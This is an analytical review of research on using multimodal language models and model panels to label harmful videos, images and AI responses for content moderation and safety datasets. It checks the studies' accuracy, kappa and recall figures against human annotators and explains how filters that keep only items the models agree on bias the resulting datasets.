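| Information | 72% | 49% | 32% | 16% |
| Hate and harassment | 78% | 44% | 28% | 11% |
| Physical | 86% | 44% | 59% | 9% |
| Clickbait | 78% | 22% | 38% | 8% |

The model did better than the crowdworkers in every category. When it assigned a category, it was usually right, but it missed more than half of the physical harms and nearly four-fifths of the clickbait.

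The model's recall averaged 46% across the six categories, but that is not close to its recall for either sexual harms or clickbait. A pooled figure also depends on how common each category is. Clickbait was the students' most common category, with 3,915 videos, and sexual harms the rarest, with 1,884. If those two counts had been swapped, the model would have found a larger share of the harms without being any better at detecting them.

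The average also combines categories that were hard for different reasons. The students found hate hard to label too, so clearer rules might help both people and models. Clickbait was hard mainly for the model and the crowdworkers, since the students agreed on it fairly well. Jo and colleagues point out that clickbait often depends on the title, and that a video such as "10 cheapest places to visit in Italy" could be either clickbait or useful advice. The students had discussed cases like this for months, whereas the model's prompt contained one line on clickbait.

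The format may have been part of the problem with physical harms, because fourteen random frames can easily miss a few seconds of violence. Single images don't have this risk. Some of these videos also wouldn't play in the crowdworkers' survey because YouTube required a login to check the viewer's age. Of the videos that the crowd marked "unavailable", the students labelled 89% as harmful, so excluding these videos removed mostly harmful ones from the comparison.

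### Why beating the crowd isn't enough

Jo and colleagues conclude that GPT-4-Turbo could replace crowdworkers as a "silver standard", but that reliable labels still need human experts. Beating the crowdworkers doesn't show that a model can replace the experts. The crowd in this study was barely better than chance, so a model could beat it and still make many mistakes.

The model missed about 5,200 of the videos that the students had labelled harmful, but raised fewer than 800 false alarms. Of the roughly 7,500 videos it called harmless, the students had labelled about 70% harmful. A filter trained on the model's labels would therefore be trained on thousands of harmful videos marked as harmless. Running the same model more times would probably not help much, because the three runs already tended to agree.

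Some of the 5,200 may be the students' mistakes, or trivial cases such as an exaggerated title. The model might also have done better with more guidance. Unlike Yeh and colleagues, Jo and colleagues left examples out of the prompt to avoid narrowing the model's reasoning. But to find out whether the remaining errors matter, a researcher has to look at the missed videos in each category, because a comparison with crowdworkers doesn't show this.

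### Professional reviewers as the reference

Newer models scored much higher in *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers work at Zefr, a brand safety company, which keeps advertisements away from videos that advertisers want to avoid. They tested six models on 1,500 videos that professional reviewers had labelled. The videos covered drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content. Children's content isn't harmful, but some advertisers, such as alcohol brands, have to avoid it.

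The best models reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.91. Answering "yes" to everything would have scored about 0.71. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, one of the best models, cost $28 for the whole collection, compared with $974 for the reviewers.

Better models probably account for only part of the improvement over GPT-4-Turbo. Levi and colleagues asked the models narrow questions, such as whether a video features alcohol, and a program counted a video as risky if any answer was yes. Recognizing a bottle is easier than deciding whether a video promotes drinking. Even so, the average again hid a weak category. GPT-4o found 92% of the risky videos about drugs and 92% of the children's videos, but only 64% of those about death and injury.

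The reviewers scored 0.98, but their score was measured differently from the models'. A senior colleague checked a sample of the reviewers' labels and may have been influenced by them, while the models were scored against labels most of which the reviewers had written. The reviewers also made some mistakes that the models didn't. One reviewer failed to put a video about Dexter, a fictional serial killer, in the death and injury category. All six models got it right, and the senior reviewer corrected the label. Any similar mistakes outside the checked sample would have counted against the models.

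In other cases, all six models were wrong. They all put a Japanese video about caffeine addiction in the drugs, alcohol and tobacco category, so a majority vote among them would have put it there too.

### Gemini on TikTok

The results were weaker on videos closer to what people ordinarily see. Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, set up accounts in France, Italy and Sweden with stated ages of 13, 16, 19 and 40, and recorded the videos TikTok showed them. They first tested four models on 300 of these videos. Two native-speaking graduate students per country labelled each video separately under 13 categories, then settled their disagreements together.

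Gemini 2.5 Flash, a low-cost model from 2025, did best. Given eight frames, the caption and a transcript, it matched the final labels on 75.2% of 290 videos (kappa 0.42). It found 52 of the 100 harmful videos and wrongly flagged 24 harmless ones. Labeling every video harmless would have matched 66% of the final labels. A stronger model might well do better, but the researchers used this one for the audit itself.

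The two annotators' first labels had a kappa of 0.54, so 0.42 looks respectable by comparison. Saffari and Pierri treat the human figure as a ceiling and calculate that Gemini reached about 70% of it in each country. However, labels that two people have discussed may be more reliable than either person's first attempt, so a model could in principle exceed this ceiling. A more direct comparison is how often one annotator's first label matched the final one. The two agreed at first on 241 of the 300 videos, and the final label for each of the other 59 matched one of their first labels, so an annotator's first label matched the final one about 90% of the time on average. This figure favors the annotators because they also wrote the final labels, but it suggests a larger gap between them and the model than the kappas do.

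The category labels were much less reliable. Gemini and the annotators both called 52 videos harmful, but they chose the same main category for only 15 of them (29%). Counting the annotators' second choice raised this to 54%. Most of the disagreements were between similar categories, such as nudity and sexually suggestive content. Such disagreements may not matter if a dataset needs only a harmful-or-harmless label, but they do if it is used to count each kind of harm.

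Studies differ on how much the pictures contribute. Gemini's kappa on TikTok was only 0.17 when given only the caption and transcript. In the brand-safety study, GPT-4o scored 0.87 with or without images. An earlier TikTok study, *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025), found that GPT-4o with text alone did better than a weaker model that was given the video. A good score on videos may therefore depend heavily on the words, so these results may apply less well to harmful images, many of which come without words.

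The TikTok audit also shows how a model's errors can change a study's conclusions. Saffari and Pierri used Gemini to label more than 5,000 further videos and found the highest rates of harm in Italy at every age. The labeling cost about $50, including a second run on the full video files. But Gemini had found 60% of the harmful videos in the Italian test set and only 33% in the French one. To correct for this, they multiplied the share of videos that Gemini had flagged by precision divided by recall, which is about 0.50/0.33 = 1.5 for France. After the correction, France had the highest rate among accounts with a stated age of 40, at about 49% compared with 38% for Italy. Italy stayed highest at the three younger ages. The correction is uncertain because it relies on fewer than 100 videos per country.

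Refusals caused a smaller error, which also varied by category. Google's safety filter blocked about 1% of the videos. Among TikTok search results for harmful content, it blocked about 4.8% of those for nudity and almost none for gambling or drugs. This changed the overall rates by at most three percentage points, but it removed some of the most explicit videos, which are the most important to count in an audit of harmful content. Levi and colleagues had turned such filters off where they could, but Saffari and Pierri left Google's on and write that turning it off would be appropriate only with formal ethics approval.

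## Omni-SafetyBench, GuardTrace-VL and OutSafe-Bench: panels that match human consensus closely

Panels of models have matched human labels much more closely than Gemini did on TikTok. *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports 92.2% accuracy and a kappa of 0.82 for a vote among five judges, and *GuardTrace-VL* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports 95.3% accuracy for a vote among three. These results are strong evidence that a vote can reproduce human labels. In both studies, however, the judges labelled what a model had written in response to an image or other input, not the image itself. A harmful response usually puts the harm into words, whereas the harm in a picture may depend on a gesture or symbol, so the same panels could well do worse on images.

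### Five judges and three questions

Pan and colleagues tested 11 models that accept images, video, audio and text together. They presented each of 972 harmful requests in 24 forms, such as typed text or a picture with speech, which gave 23,328 prompts. Five judge models (Qwen-Max, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3) then decided, from text alone, whether the tested model had understood the input, whether its response was harmful, and whether it had refused.

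To check the votes, three trained annotators independently labelled 500 responses, sampled in proportion across models and types of input. Their majority label was the reference. Pan and colleagues don't mention whether the annotators could see the judges' answers.

| Question | Accuracy | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Understood the input | 94.2% | 0.86 |
| Harmful | 89.6% | 0.78 |
| Refused | 92.8% | 0.83 |
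| Average | 92.2% | 0.82 |

The 92.2% and 0.82 are averages over three questions, only one of which is about harm. On the harm question, the figures are 89.6% and 0.78, the lowest in the table. The published precision (0.87) and F1 score (0.88) for that question imply a recall of about 0.89, so the panel missed roughly one harmful response in nine.

Pan and colleagues attribute 61.5% of the disagreements about harm to borderline severity, 25.6% to cultural context and 12.8% to mistakes by the judges. However, they analysed 39 disagreements, while 89.6% accuracy on 500 responses implies 52. The average accuracy of 92.2% would give 39, so they may have used that figure by mistake. A disagreement about severity can also be a mistake by the judges, if the annotators applied the definition correctly.

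The judges split three to two on harm for 11.6% of responses, and the researchers sent all of these to people for review. If all 11 models answered every prompt, that would be about 30,000 responses to review for this question alone. The paper doesn't specify whether the 89.6% figure counts these narrow votes as they stood. If it does, the final labels may be more accurate than 89.6% because of the review. If the researchers had already corrected or removed the narrow votes, the vote by itself would be less accurate than 89.6%.

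### Margins of error for accuracy and kappa

An accuracy p measured on n randomly chosen items has a 95% margin of error of about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.922 and n = 500, this is 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points either way. The margin for kappa also depends on the chance agreement, which papers seldom print. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives it:

p_e = (p_o − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.922 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.57.

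Dividing the margin for accuracy by 1 − p_e gives an approximate margin for kappa, which is 0.024/0.43 here, or about 0.05. So a kappa of 0.82 is compatible with a true value between about 0.77 and 0.87.

This calculation treats the averages as coming from a single question. For the harm question alone, the margin is 2.7 points for accuracy and about 0.06 for kappa, which puts kappa between 0.72 and 0.84. These ranges cover only sampling error. A larger sample would not correct any misunderstanding by the annotators of the definition of harm.

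Readers can also use the formula to check whether published figures are consistent. Models did label images in one step of the project, when GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked whether each generated picture showed the intended harmful content. Both accepted 80.6% of the pictures, both rejected 11.8%, and they disagreed on 7.6%. Pan and colleagues report a kappa of 0.78, but these percentages give about 0.71 however the disagreements were divided between the two models. The percentages may come from the first round of checking and the kappa from two rounds. People reviewed only the pictures on which the models still disagreed after a second attempt, so the study provides no human check of the pictures both models accepted.

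### Three judges and 150 items

Xiang and colleagues were building a filter for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Such a model may reason through how to open a locked electrical box and then advise the user to call a professional, so a filter that reads only the answer would miss the harmful reasoning. Three judge models with freely available weights (Gemma 3 27B, Mistral Small 3.2 24B and Qwen2.5-VL 32B) received the image, question, reasoning and answer, and labelled each item safe, potentially harmful or harmful. Because the judges saw the image, this task is closer to image labelling than the one in *Omni-SafetyBench*.

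The researchers then compared the majority vote with expert labels on 150 random items from their test set, leaving out items on which the judges gave three different labels. Accuracy was 95.33%, precision 93.75% and recall 91.84%. Only one set of counts for 150 items fits all three percentages:

| | Experts: harmful | Experts: not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Vote: harmful | 45 | 3 |
| Vote: not harmful | 4 | 98 |

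The paper gives no kappa for the vote, but these counts imply one of 0.89. With seven errors in 150 items, the 95% interval for accuracy runs from about 91% to 98%. (This uses Wilson's method, which works better than the simple formula for percentages close to 100.) Recall is based on only 49 harmful items, so its interval is much wider, from about 81% to 97%.

Leaving out the three-way splits probably raised the accuracy, since the panel is least useful on those items. The experts also seem to have seen the panel's answers. For the test set, three experts with at least two years' experience in AI safety audited provisional labels taken from the panel's vote. The 95% may therefore partly measure how often the experts left a label unchanged.

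Xiang and colleagues measured the experts' agreement only on items where the judges had split three ways, and found a Fleiss' kappa of 0.74. This is respectable for the hardest items, but it can't be compared with the panel's 0.89, which excludes them.

The 150 items may also have been unusually easy. A single stronger model, Qwen3-VL-Plus, matched the experts on 144 of them (96.0%), but on only 85.3% of the full test set of 2,000. At 85.3% accuracy, it would get about 128 of 150 random items right, and 144 would be very unlikely. The difference may instead come from the prompts, which had a large effect in this study. Qwen2.5-VL, one of the three judges, matched experts on 90% of 150 training items with the group's full prompt, and on 62% with Llama Guard's default prompt.

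Qwen3-VL-Plus got one more item right than the panel, so the study is better evidence that models can label this material than that voting improves the labels. Still, a vote among three free models that matches a stronger commercial model is useful to a group that wants to run its own judges. Xiang and colleagues also argue that their judges have diverse views, because their answers were only moderately similar on 500 items where the vote was two to one. But the similarity had to be low, since exactly one pair of judges agrees on each such item. Similarity of answers also doesn't show how often judges make the same mistake.

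### A panel with weights

Some groups give more influence to judges they consider reliable. Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *OutSafe-Bench*, had five judges score material on nine kinds of risk, such as violence and hatred, privacy, and copyright. Each score ran from 0 (completely safe) to 9 (extremely unsafe). The panel's score is a weighted average:

panel score = λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂ + λ₃r₃ + λ₄r₄ + λ₅r₅,

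where r is a judge's score and λ its weight.

The benchmark includes 4,500 images, but the judges did not receive the images. They scored descriptions written by the model under test, so they couldn't take into account a gun that a description left out. The researchers also removed images that models failed to describe accurately, which probably made the remaining ones easier to score.

The weights came from each judge's accuracy on two text benchmarks. One was *CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025), which has 900 items, each with a majority label from about 21 crowdworkers, according to the Stanford AIMS Lab's page on it. The weights ranged from 0.189 for GPT-4o mini to 0.206 for GPT-4o, while equal weights would be 0.200, so the weighted score can differ from a plain average by only about 0.1 on the nine-point scale. In a yes-or-no vote the weights would make no difference, because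 any three of the five judges hold at least 58% of the total weight.

Three trained raters independently scored 936 items, spread evenly over the nine risks and including 180 images. The researchers compared the two sets of scores with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the items in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.57 overall and 0.77 for the images (95% interval roughly 0.70 to 0.83).

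The result for images is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the panel would assign the right labels. If the panel gave every image half the raters' score, the rank correlation would be 1. But a filter that blocked every image the panel scored above 5 would let through most or all of the images that the raters scored above 5. A rank correlation of 0.77 is therefore not comparable with a kappa of 0.78.

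The evidence that weighting helps is also weak. In the main text of *OutSafe-Bench*, the correlation with the raters is 0.568 for the weighted panel, 0.559 for the best single judge and 0.536 for a plain average. The supplement gives 0.506 for the weighted panel, 0.421 for the single judge and 0.473 for the plain average, apparently for the same 936 items. The weighted panel has the highest correlation both times, but the plain average is worse than the single judge in the main text and better in the supplement. The published weights are nearly equal, so they seem unlikely to explain the gap of about 0.03 between the weighted and plain averages. The paper also describes the weights as based on each judge's correlation with human ratings, so the researchers may have tested different weights from the ones they published.

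### Human agreement as a yardstick

The three annotators in *Omni-SafetyBench* agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.84. Pan and colleagues compare this with the panel's 0.82 and conclude that most of the disagreement between panel and people comes from ambiguity in the task. Such a comparison is somewhat useful. If trained annotators who had studied the definitions reached only 0.50, the definitions would probably be unclear, and it would be unreasonable to expect 0.90 from a panel.

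However, as with the TikTok labels, human agreement is not a strict ceiling. The human kappa presumably compares individuals, while the panel's compares it with a majority of three, which contains fewer slips than any one person's labels. Suppose half of a set of images are harmful, and three annotators each label 90% correctly, making their mistakes independently. Two of them agree on 0.90² + 0.10² = 82% of the images, a kappa of 0.64. Their majority label is right on 97.2%. A model that is right on 95% would then match the majority on

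0.95 × 0.972 + 0.05 × 0.028 = 92.5%

of the images, a kappa of 0.85, which is far above the "ceiling" of 0.64.

A fourth person exactly as good as the other three would also exceed it, matching the majority on 87.8% of the images (kappa 0.76). This makes the result in *Omni-SafetyBench* look less impressive. Under the same assumptions, annotators whose kappa with each other is 0.84 would each be right about 96% of the time, and a fourth annotator like them would have a kappa of about 0.91 with their majority. The panel's kappa was 0.82 on average and 0.78 for harm, so it was probably a worse labeller than one more trained annotator would have been, although 0.82 and 0.84 look almost equal. Real annotators don't make their mistakes independently, so the 0.91 is only a rough guide. A better comparison would score each annotator and the panel against the same other people.

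### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn that comparison into a statistical test of whether a model represents a group of annotators at least as well as a member of the group does. The test needs at least three annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items. A researcher can apply it to a panel by treating the majority vote as the model's answer.

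The researcher leaves out one annotator, j, and looks at each item in turn. What share of the remaining annotators gave the same label as the model, and what share gave the same label as j? Two fractions summarize the answers:

- ρ_model is the fraction of items on which the model's share is at least as high as j's
- ρ_j is the fraction of items on which j's share is at least as high as the model's

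Ties count towards both. The model beats annotator j if a significance test supports

ρ_model > ρ_j − ε,

where ε is an allowance for the lower cost of using a model. The researcher repeats this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests, and the model passes if it beats at least half of them. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 when they are trained and 0.1 when they are crowdworkers.

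The size of the allowance can decide whether a model passes. If a model and an annotator tie on 80 of 100 images, and the model does better on 6 and the annotator on 14, then ρ_model is 0.86 and ρ_j is 0.94. With the allowance for experts, the model passes against this annotator (p ≈ 0.004). With the allowance for trained annotators it just misses significance (p ≈ 0.06), and with the one for crowdworkers it misses by a wide margin. A model can therefore pass the test while doing worse than the people it would replace, and the allowance is largest for experts. Calderon and colleagues justify this by the higher cost of experts, but a group labelling child abuse or self-harm may not want to accept lower accuracy to save money.

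The paper also proves that the best possible labeller under this test always gives the annotators' majority label. Such a labeller would tie with or beat every annotator on every item. A model can therefore represent a group better than its members do, but it also scores higher on this test when it repeats the majority's mistakes.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them. Results also varied within datasets. On photographs of skin lesions, the models passed for features involving colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. Overall, voting across models and prompts did no better than using single models with four labelled examples in the prompt.

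None of the three studies of safety panels reports this test, although each had three human labellers and enough items to run it. Xiang and colleagues would also need labels from experts who hadn't seen the panel's votes.

### Criticism and a revised test

In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), including the original test's three authors, object that the test requires the same annotators to label every item. Its formulas allow for some gaps, but each annotator still has to label enough items for a separate comparison. Crowdworkers often label only a few items, and many datasets don't record who wrote which label. *AltRA-Test* also replaces the fixed allowance with one that depends on how much the annotators disagree.

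Their version takes three human labels per item, replaces one at random with the model's label and measures how the agreement within the group changes. It repeats this on many random resamples of the items. The model passes if the data show that agreement falls by less than

ε = 0.1 × (1 − human agreement),

with agreement measured by Krippendorff's alpha. If the annotators have an alpha of 0.80, the model may lower it by at most 0.02. If they have 0.40, it may lower it by 0.06. So the model has to meet a stricter standard where people agree closely.

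In simulations with known correct labels, the revised test accepted more of the models that were better than the annotators, while its rate of wrongly accepting models stayed the same. With 200 items, it accepted 98% of the better models and fewer than 5% of the worse ones. With 100 items, it still accepted 88% of the better ones.

One real image collection, CIFAR-10H, also has known correct labels, because it consists of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Omar and colleagues tried 45 combinations of model and prompt on it. Eight of the nine that were at least as accurate as the average annotator passed the test, and none of the other 36 did. This is good evidence that the test works on images with a clear right answer, but harm categories are often less clear. On a collection of hate speech, none of the models passed with the default prompt.

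Passing the test is weak evidence when the annotators hardly agree. In the simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where agreement is at least 0.2. They also acknowledge that no test based on human labels can detect a bias that the annotators and the model share.

Trying many models and prompts also makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of automatic grading of students' answers, applied the original test to 5,787 combinations of model, prompt and grading criterion. About 42% of the combinations passed, but 90 of the 103 criteria had at least one that did. Each criterion had an average of 56 attempts, so some of those passes may be luck, and the study treats its best results as an upper bound. A group that picks the best of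 many panels or prompts for labelling images should therefore retest it on images that were not used to pick it.

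## SafeAtlas-VL and SafeVision: keeping only images on which the models agree

Most of the safety panels described so far labelled text that a model had written. SafeAtlas-VL and SafeVision instead use models to assign harm categories to the images themselves. Both keep an image in their datasets only if all the models agree on its label, rather than taking a majority vote. This makes the remaining labels more accurate but removes many of the images that are hardest to judge.

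### Four models confirm a proposed category

*SafeVision* took its training images from LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web. A small classifier first proposed a category for each image, such as hate, violence or self-harm. Four multimodal models then checked the proposal, and *SafeVision* kept an image only if all four confirmed the category. Two of the four were different sizes of the same model, InternVL2.5. The finished dataset has about 533,000 images.

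Confirming a proposed category is much easier than choosing one. The group later had the larger InternVL2.5 choose the category itself for 2,454 images from the dataset. It picked the dataset's category for only 53.4% of the images and labelled about 65% of the harmful ones safe, although the same model had presumably confirmed the category of all those harmful images during the filtering. The test prompt listed all the categories together, which may have made the task harder. Even so, a yes from four models to "is this violence?" is weaker evidence than the same fourAI models each picking violence from a list.

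After each round of training, the researchers had the new filter and three of the original models check the images again, and removed those whose weighted score was too low. The filter's weight increased with each round. In a test on part of the dataset, the share of images removed had fallen below 1% by about the fourth round. This may mean that few wrong labels were left, but a filter trained on wrong labels tends to repeat them, so it would also have voted to keep some mislabeled images.

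The published procedure doesn't include a human check of these labels. The best indirect evidence of their accuracy comes from a separate set of 2,863 images that the researchers labelled by hand. The finished filter matched 91.3% of those labels, compared with 92.0% on the machine-labelled test images. On two collections from other groups, UnsafeBench and the LLaVAGuard dataset, it matched only 71.4% and 79.5%. GPT-4o did worse than the filter on both, so these collections are probably harder, or their categories less clear.

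### Two judges from one company

In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had AI models choose the labels. They began with 238 million images, most from the web and the rest from image generators, and used an automatic matching tool to find those that resembled written descriptions of 55 kinds of harm. GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o then each gave an image a safety level and, if it wasn't clearly safe, one of 15 harm categories, including privacy, fraud and "toxic" content such as gore. The researchers kept the images on which the two models agreed. A third model, Qwen3.5, repaired malformed answers and category names that weren't on the list, but it didn't settle disagreements between the other two.

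The training set contains 228,727 images labelled in this way, 68% of them as safe. It also has about 1.3 million labels for requests and responses, which the researchers produced differently. The paper doesn't report how many images the two judges disagreed on, so readers can't tell what share of the candidates the rule removed.

Both judges are OpenAI models, so their agreement is probably weaker evidence than agreement between models from two companies would be.

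### What the filter removes

In an invented example of this effect, two judges label 1,000 images, which the table sorts by true category. For simplicity, we assume that whenever both judges are wrong they give the same label, so whenever they differ one of them is right.

| True category | Images | Both right | Judges differ | Both wrong | Share discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 600 | 540 | 48 | 12 | 8% |
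| Sexual | 150 | 135 | 12 | 3 | 8% |
| Violence | 150 | 120 | 24 | 6 | 16% |
| Hate | 60 | 27 | 24 | 9 | 40% |
| Self-harm | 40 | 18 | 12 | 10 | 30% |
| Total | 1,000 | 840 | 120 | 40 | 12% |

If each judge is right on half of the images where they differ, each has an accuracy of (840 + 60)/1,000 = 90%. The filter keeps the 880 images on which they agree, and 840 of those labels are right, so accuracy rises to 95.5%. It removes 60 wrong labels and 60 right ones from each judge's set, but keeps all 40 mistakes the judges share.

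The dataset keeps 92% of the sexual images but only 60% of the hateful ones, so hateful images fall from 6.0% of the collection to 4.1%. A quarter of the hateful images it keeps have the wrong label. Publishing only the overall figures, 88% kept and 95.5% accurate, would hide how much worse the results are for hateful images.

Requiring four judges to agree widens the differences between categories in how many harmful images are kept. Suppose each judge recognizes 95% of sexual images and 70% of hateful ones, and the judges make their mistakes independently. All four would then confirm 0.95⁴ = 81% of the sexual images but only 0.70⁴ = 24% of the hateful ones. Real judges share some of their mistakes, so the filter would lose fewer correctly labeled images than this, but it would also let more wrong labels through.

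The training set for *SafeVision* is very uneven, with 324,322 sexual images, 3,255 hateful ones and 250 showing self-harm. Much of the imbalance may reflect what is on the web. The paper gives no counts from before the filtering, so it is unknown how much the filter added to the imbalance.

Many of the images on which judges differ are borderline, such as a tattoo that might be a hate symbol or a photograph of a bandaged wrist. Few images like these remain to train a filter, although it will have to classify them in use. A validation sample drawn after the disagreements are removed leaves them out too. In the example, such a sample would put the judges' accuracy at 95.5%, although each judge is right on 90% of the images that people post. Yeh and colleagues similarly made their test easier by leaving out the photographs with middling ratings.

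Some evidence suggests that agreement filters don't always select easy items. For *PADMÉ* (2026), a study of how well models evaluate AI agents, three people compared 150 pairs of items and rated their own confidence from 0 (a guess) to 2 (certain). They agreed more on the pairs that remained after model judges had filtered them. But they weren't significantly more confident about the pairs either judge kept than about those it removed, and their average confidence after filtering was still only 1.51. With 150 pairs, the study could easily have missed a modest difference, and the items weren't images. Still, an image that confuses two models may be obvious to a person, so some of the discarded images probably aren't borderline.

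### The audit of 4,500 items

Wang, Zhu and colleagues report that human reviewers checked 4,500 items and found 94.3% of them correct. The sample had 100 images from each of the 15 harm categories, each with one request and one response. Reviewers checked whether all three fitted the assigned category, whether the request was about the image, and whether the response addressed the request.

The 94.3% covers all three kinds of item together and implies about 257 errors. Depending on how many of those errors were in the images, between 83% and 100% of the 1,500 images were correct. The sample is large enough to estimate the overall figure to within about a percentage point, but that doesn't narrow the range for images alone.

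The audit also took place before the researchers built the final dataset, and they used it to improve their search descriptions and prompts. The final labels may therefore be better than the audited ones. It is unclear whether the reviewers were checking the two judges' labels, because the appendix describes the review as part of generating requests and responses, a stage at which an image's category came from the automatic matching tool. The reviewers asked whether items fitted a harm category, so the audit gives no evidence about harmful images that both judges had labelled safe.

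### Why it matters that reviewers see the label

In an audit, a person sees a proposed label and decides whether it is correct. In blind labelling, the person sees only the image and the definitions. The results can differ because many images have more than one defensible label. A reviewer shown a picture of a wounded arm labelled "violence" may well accept that label, and might equally have accepted "self-harm". In blind labelling, the reviewer has to choose one, and the choice counts as a disagreement if it differs from the proposed label.

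People also tend to go along with suggestions. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 crowdworkers, who assigned themes such as vaccine hesitancy to quotes from community discussions. Some workers saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, and others saw no suggestions. Workers who saw suggestions accepted many of them, which changed the distribution of the labels. When the researchers scored the models against those labels, measured performance rose significantly. Workers also took longer with suggestions, at 66 to 91 seconds per quote compared with 54 without, although part of the increase may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

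These were crowdworkers making subjective judgements about text, and trained reviewers may resist suggestions better. But the problem also appears in tasks with a definite answer. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected emissions figures that an AI system had marked up in tables. Those with a more favourable attitude to AI corrected the system less often and missed more of its errors. More sceptical people also changed some correct entries, but were more accurate overall. An audit's result may therefore depend partly on who the reviewers are.

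An audit in which reviewers only mark labels "correct" or "incorrect" doesn't yield a Cohen's kappa either, because the reviewers assign no labels of their own, and calculating chance agreement requires the frequencies of those labels. If reviewers also correct each wrong label, a researcher can calculate a kappa, but it will probably be too high because the reviewers started from the model's answer. An audit can estimate precision, but it can't estimate recall unless reviewers also search the rest of the collection for images that should have been in the category.

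Researchers can use model suggestions while limiting their influence on annotators. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of how to label short texts in several languages, annotators saw the model's answer only after making their own first judgement, so the first judgements could be used to measure agreement. The model's answers still helped them notice examples they had overlooked, such as an Italian sentence about food that didn't look vegetarian.

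### What people choose for themselves

Wang, Zhu and colleagues also had five annotators label 600 items themselves, including 200 images, using the dataset's five safety levels, from clearly safe to clearly unsafe. The dataset's label matched the annotators' most common choice on 52.5% of the items and was within one level of it on 83.8%. The weighted kappa, which penalizes large differences more than small ones, was 0.734.

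The 94.3% and 52.5% figures measure different properties of the labels, so the lower one should not be read as their real accuracy. Choosing among five levels is harder than confirming a category, and most of the mismatches were between neighbouring levels. However, only the 52.5% figure is based on people's own answers about how harmful an item is.

The filter trained on the dataset matched the annotators on 59.8% of the items, more often than the dataset's own labels did. This can happen when some label errors are random, since training on many examples tends to average them out. Training wouldn't remove errors that the judges make consistently.

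*ShieldCLIP* compared its automatic labels with annotators' judgments of whether 1,000 generated images and their captions were harmful. The labels matched the annotators' majority on 81% of the images and 86% of the captions. The sample contained equal numbers of images labelled safe and unsafe, so chance agreement is 0.50 however the annotators answered, and kappa is 0.62 for the images. The 81% match is lower than the 94.3% audit result, but these two figures are not enough to tell which dataset has the better labels.

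### Counting the corrections

In *MAVEN* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026), people reviewed every label the models assigned, and the paper reports how many they changed. The dataset contains 1,157 items with an image and text, mostly from news and social media. The labels record how far an item supports or violates six social values (peace, development, equity, justice, democracy and freedom) on a scale from −2 to +2, rather than sorting items into harm categories. Three models labelled each item three times, and the majority of the nine answers became the label. The reviewers were eight trained people, six of them experts in the subject, who settled difficult cases by discussion.

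The reviewers changed 15.6% of the labels, ranging from 3.9% for democracy to 25.1% for peace. This breakdown is more informative than a single figure for correct labels because it shows where the vote was weak. The changes also show that the reviewers didn't simply approve every label. The vote's error rate is probably higher than 15.6%, since reviewers who see a plausible but wrong label will sometimes leave it unchanged.

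Agreement among the models was a poor predictor of which labels people would change. By weighted kappa, the three models agreed most on peace (0.65), the value with the most corrections, and least on democracy (0.35), the value with the fewest. One reason is that few items probably involved democracy, and kappa is often low for rare categories. But if the researchers had used low kappa to decide which labels needed human review, they would have started with the value that needed the fewest corrections.

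The reviewers had worked together from the models' labels, so the researchers couldn't calculate how well they agreed with each other. The researchers had all eight reviewers label 600 of the items again, separately and without seeing the vote. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.817, which is good evidence that the scoring rules are clear. The paper doesn't report how often the vote matched these new labels, which would have been a blind test of the vote.

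Another result suggests that the models' votes may have influenced the final labels. When Zhao and colleagues scored 13 existing models against the corrected dataset, the three that had voted ranked in the top three on the study's main measure. This could be because reviewers accepted too many of those models' answers, or because the three are good models, which may be why the researchers chose them.

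### Keeping the disagreement as a label

For requests and responses, Wang, Zhu and colleagues had three safety models label each item and did not discard items when the models disagreed. Qwen3Guard could answer safe, controversial or unsafe, while GuardReasoner-VL and Llama Guard 4 could answer only safe or unsafe. This allows 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations of answers.

The researchers ran the three models on two existing collections of items labelled safe or unsafe. For each combination of model answers, they calculated the share of items whose existing label was unsafe. They then grouped combinations with similar shares into five levels, reserving the top and bottom levels for unanimous answers.

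| Level | Unsafe requests | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Safe core | 2.7% | 6.6% |
| Safe-leaning disputed | 21.1% | 29.8% |
| Boundary uncertain | 55.8% | 48.5% |
| Unsafe-leaning disputed | 84.7% | 76.9% |
| Unsafe core | 96.5% | 96.6% |

A safe-or-unsafe label would treat a request with a 21% chance of being unsafe the same as one with a 3% chance. With five levels, a cautious user can block both of the middle levels that lean towards unsafe, and a more permissive one can block only the unanimous cases. The percentages would change in a collection with more or less harmful material, but the order of the levels probably wouldn't.

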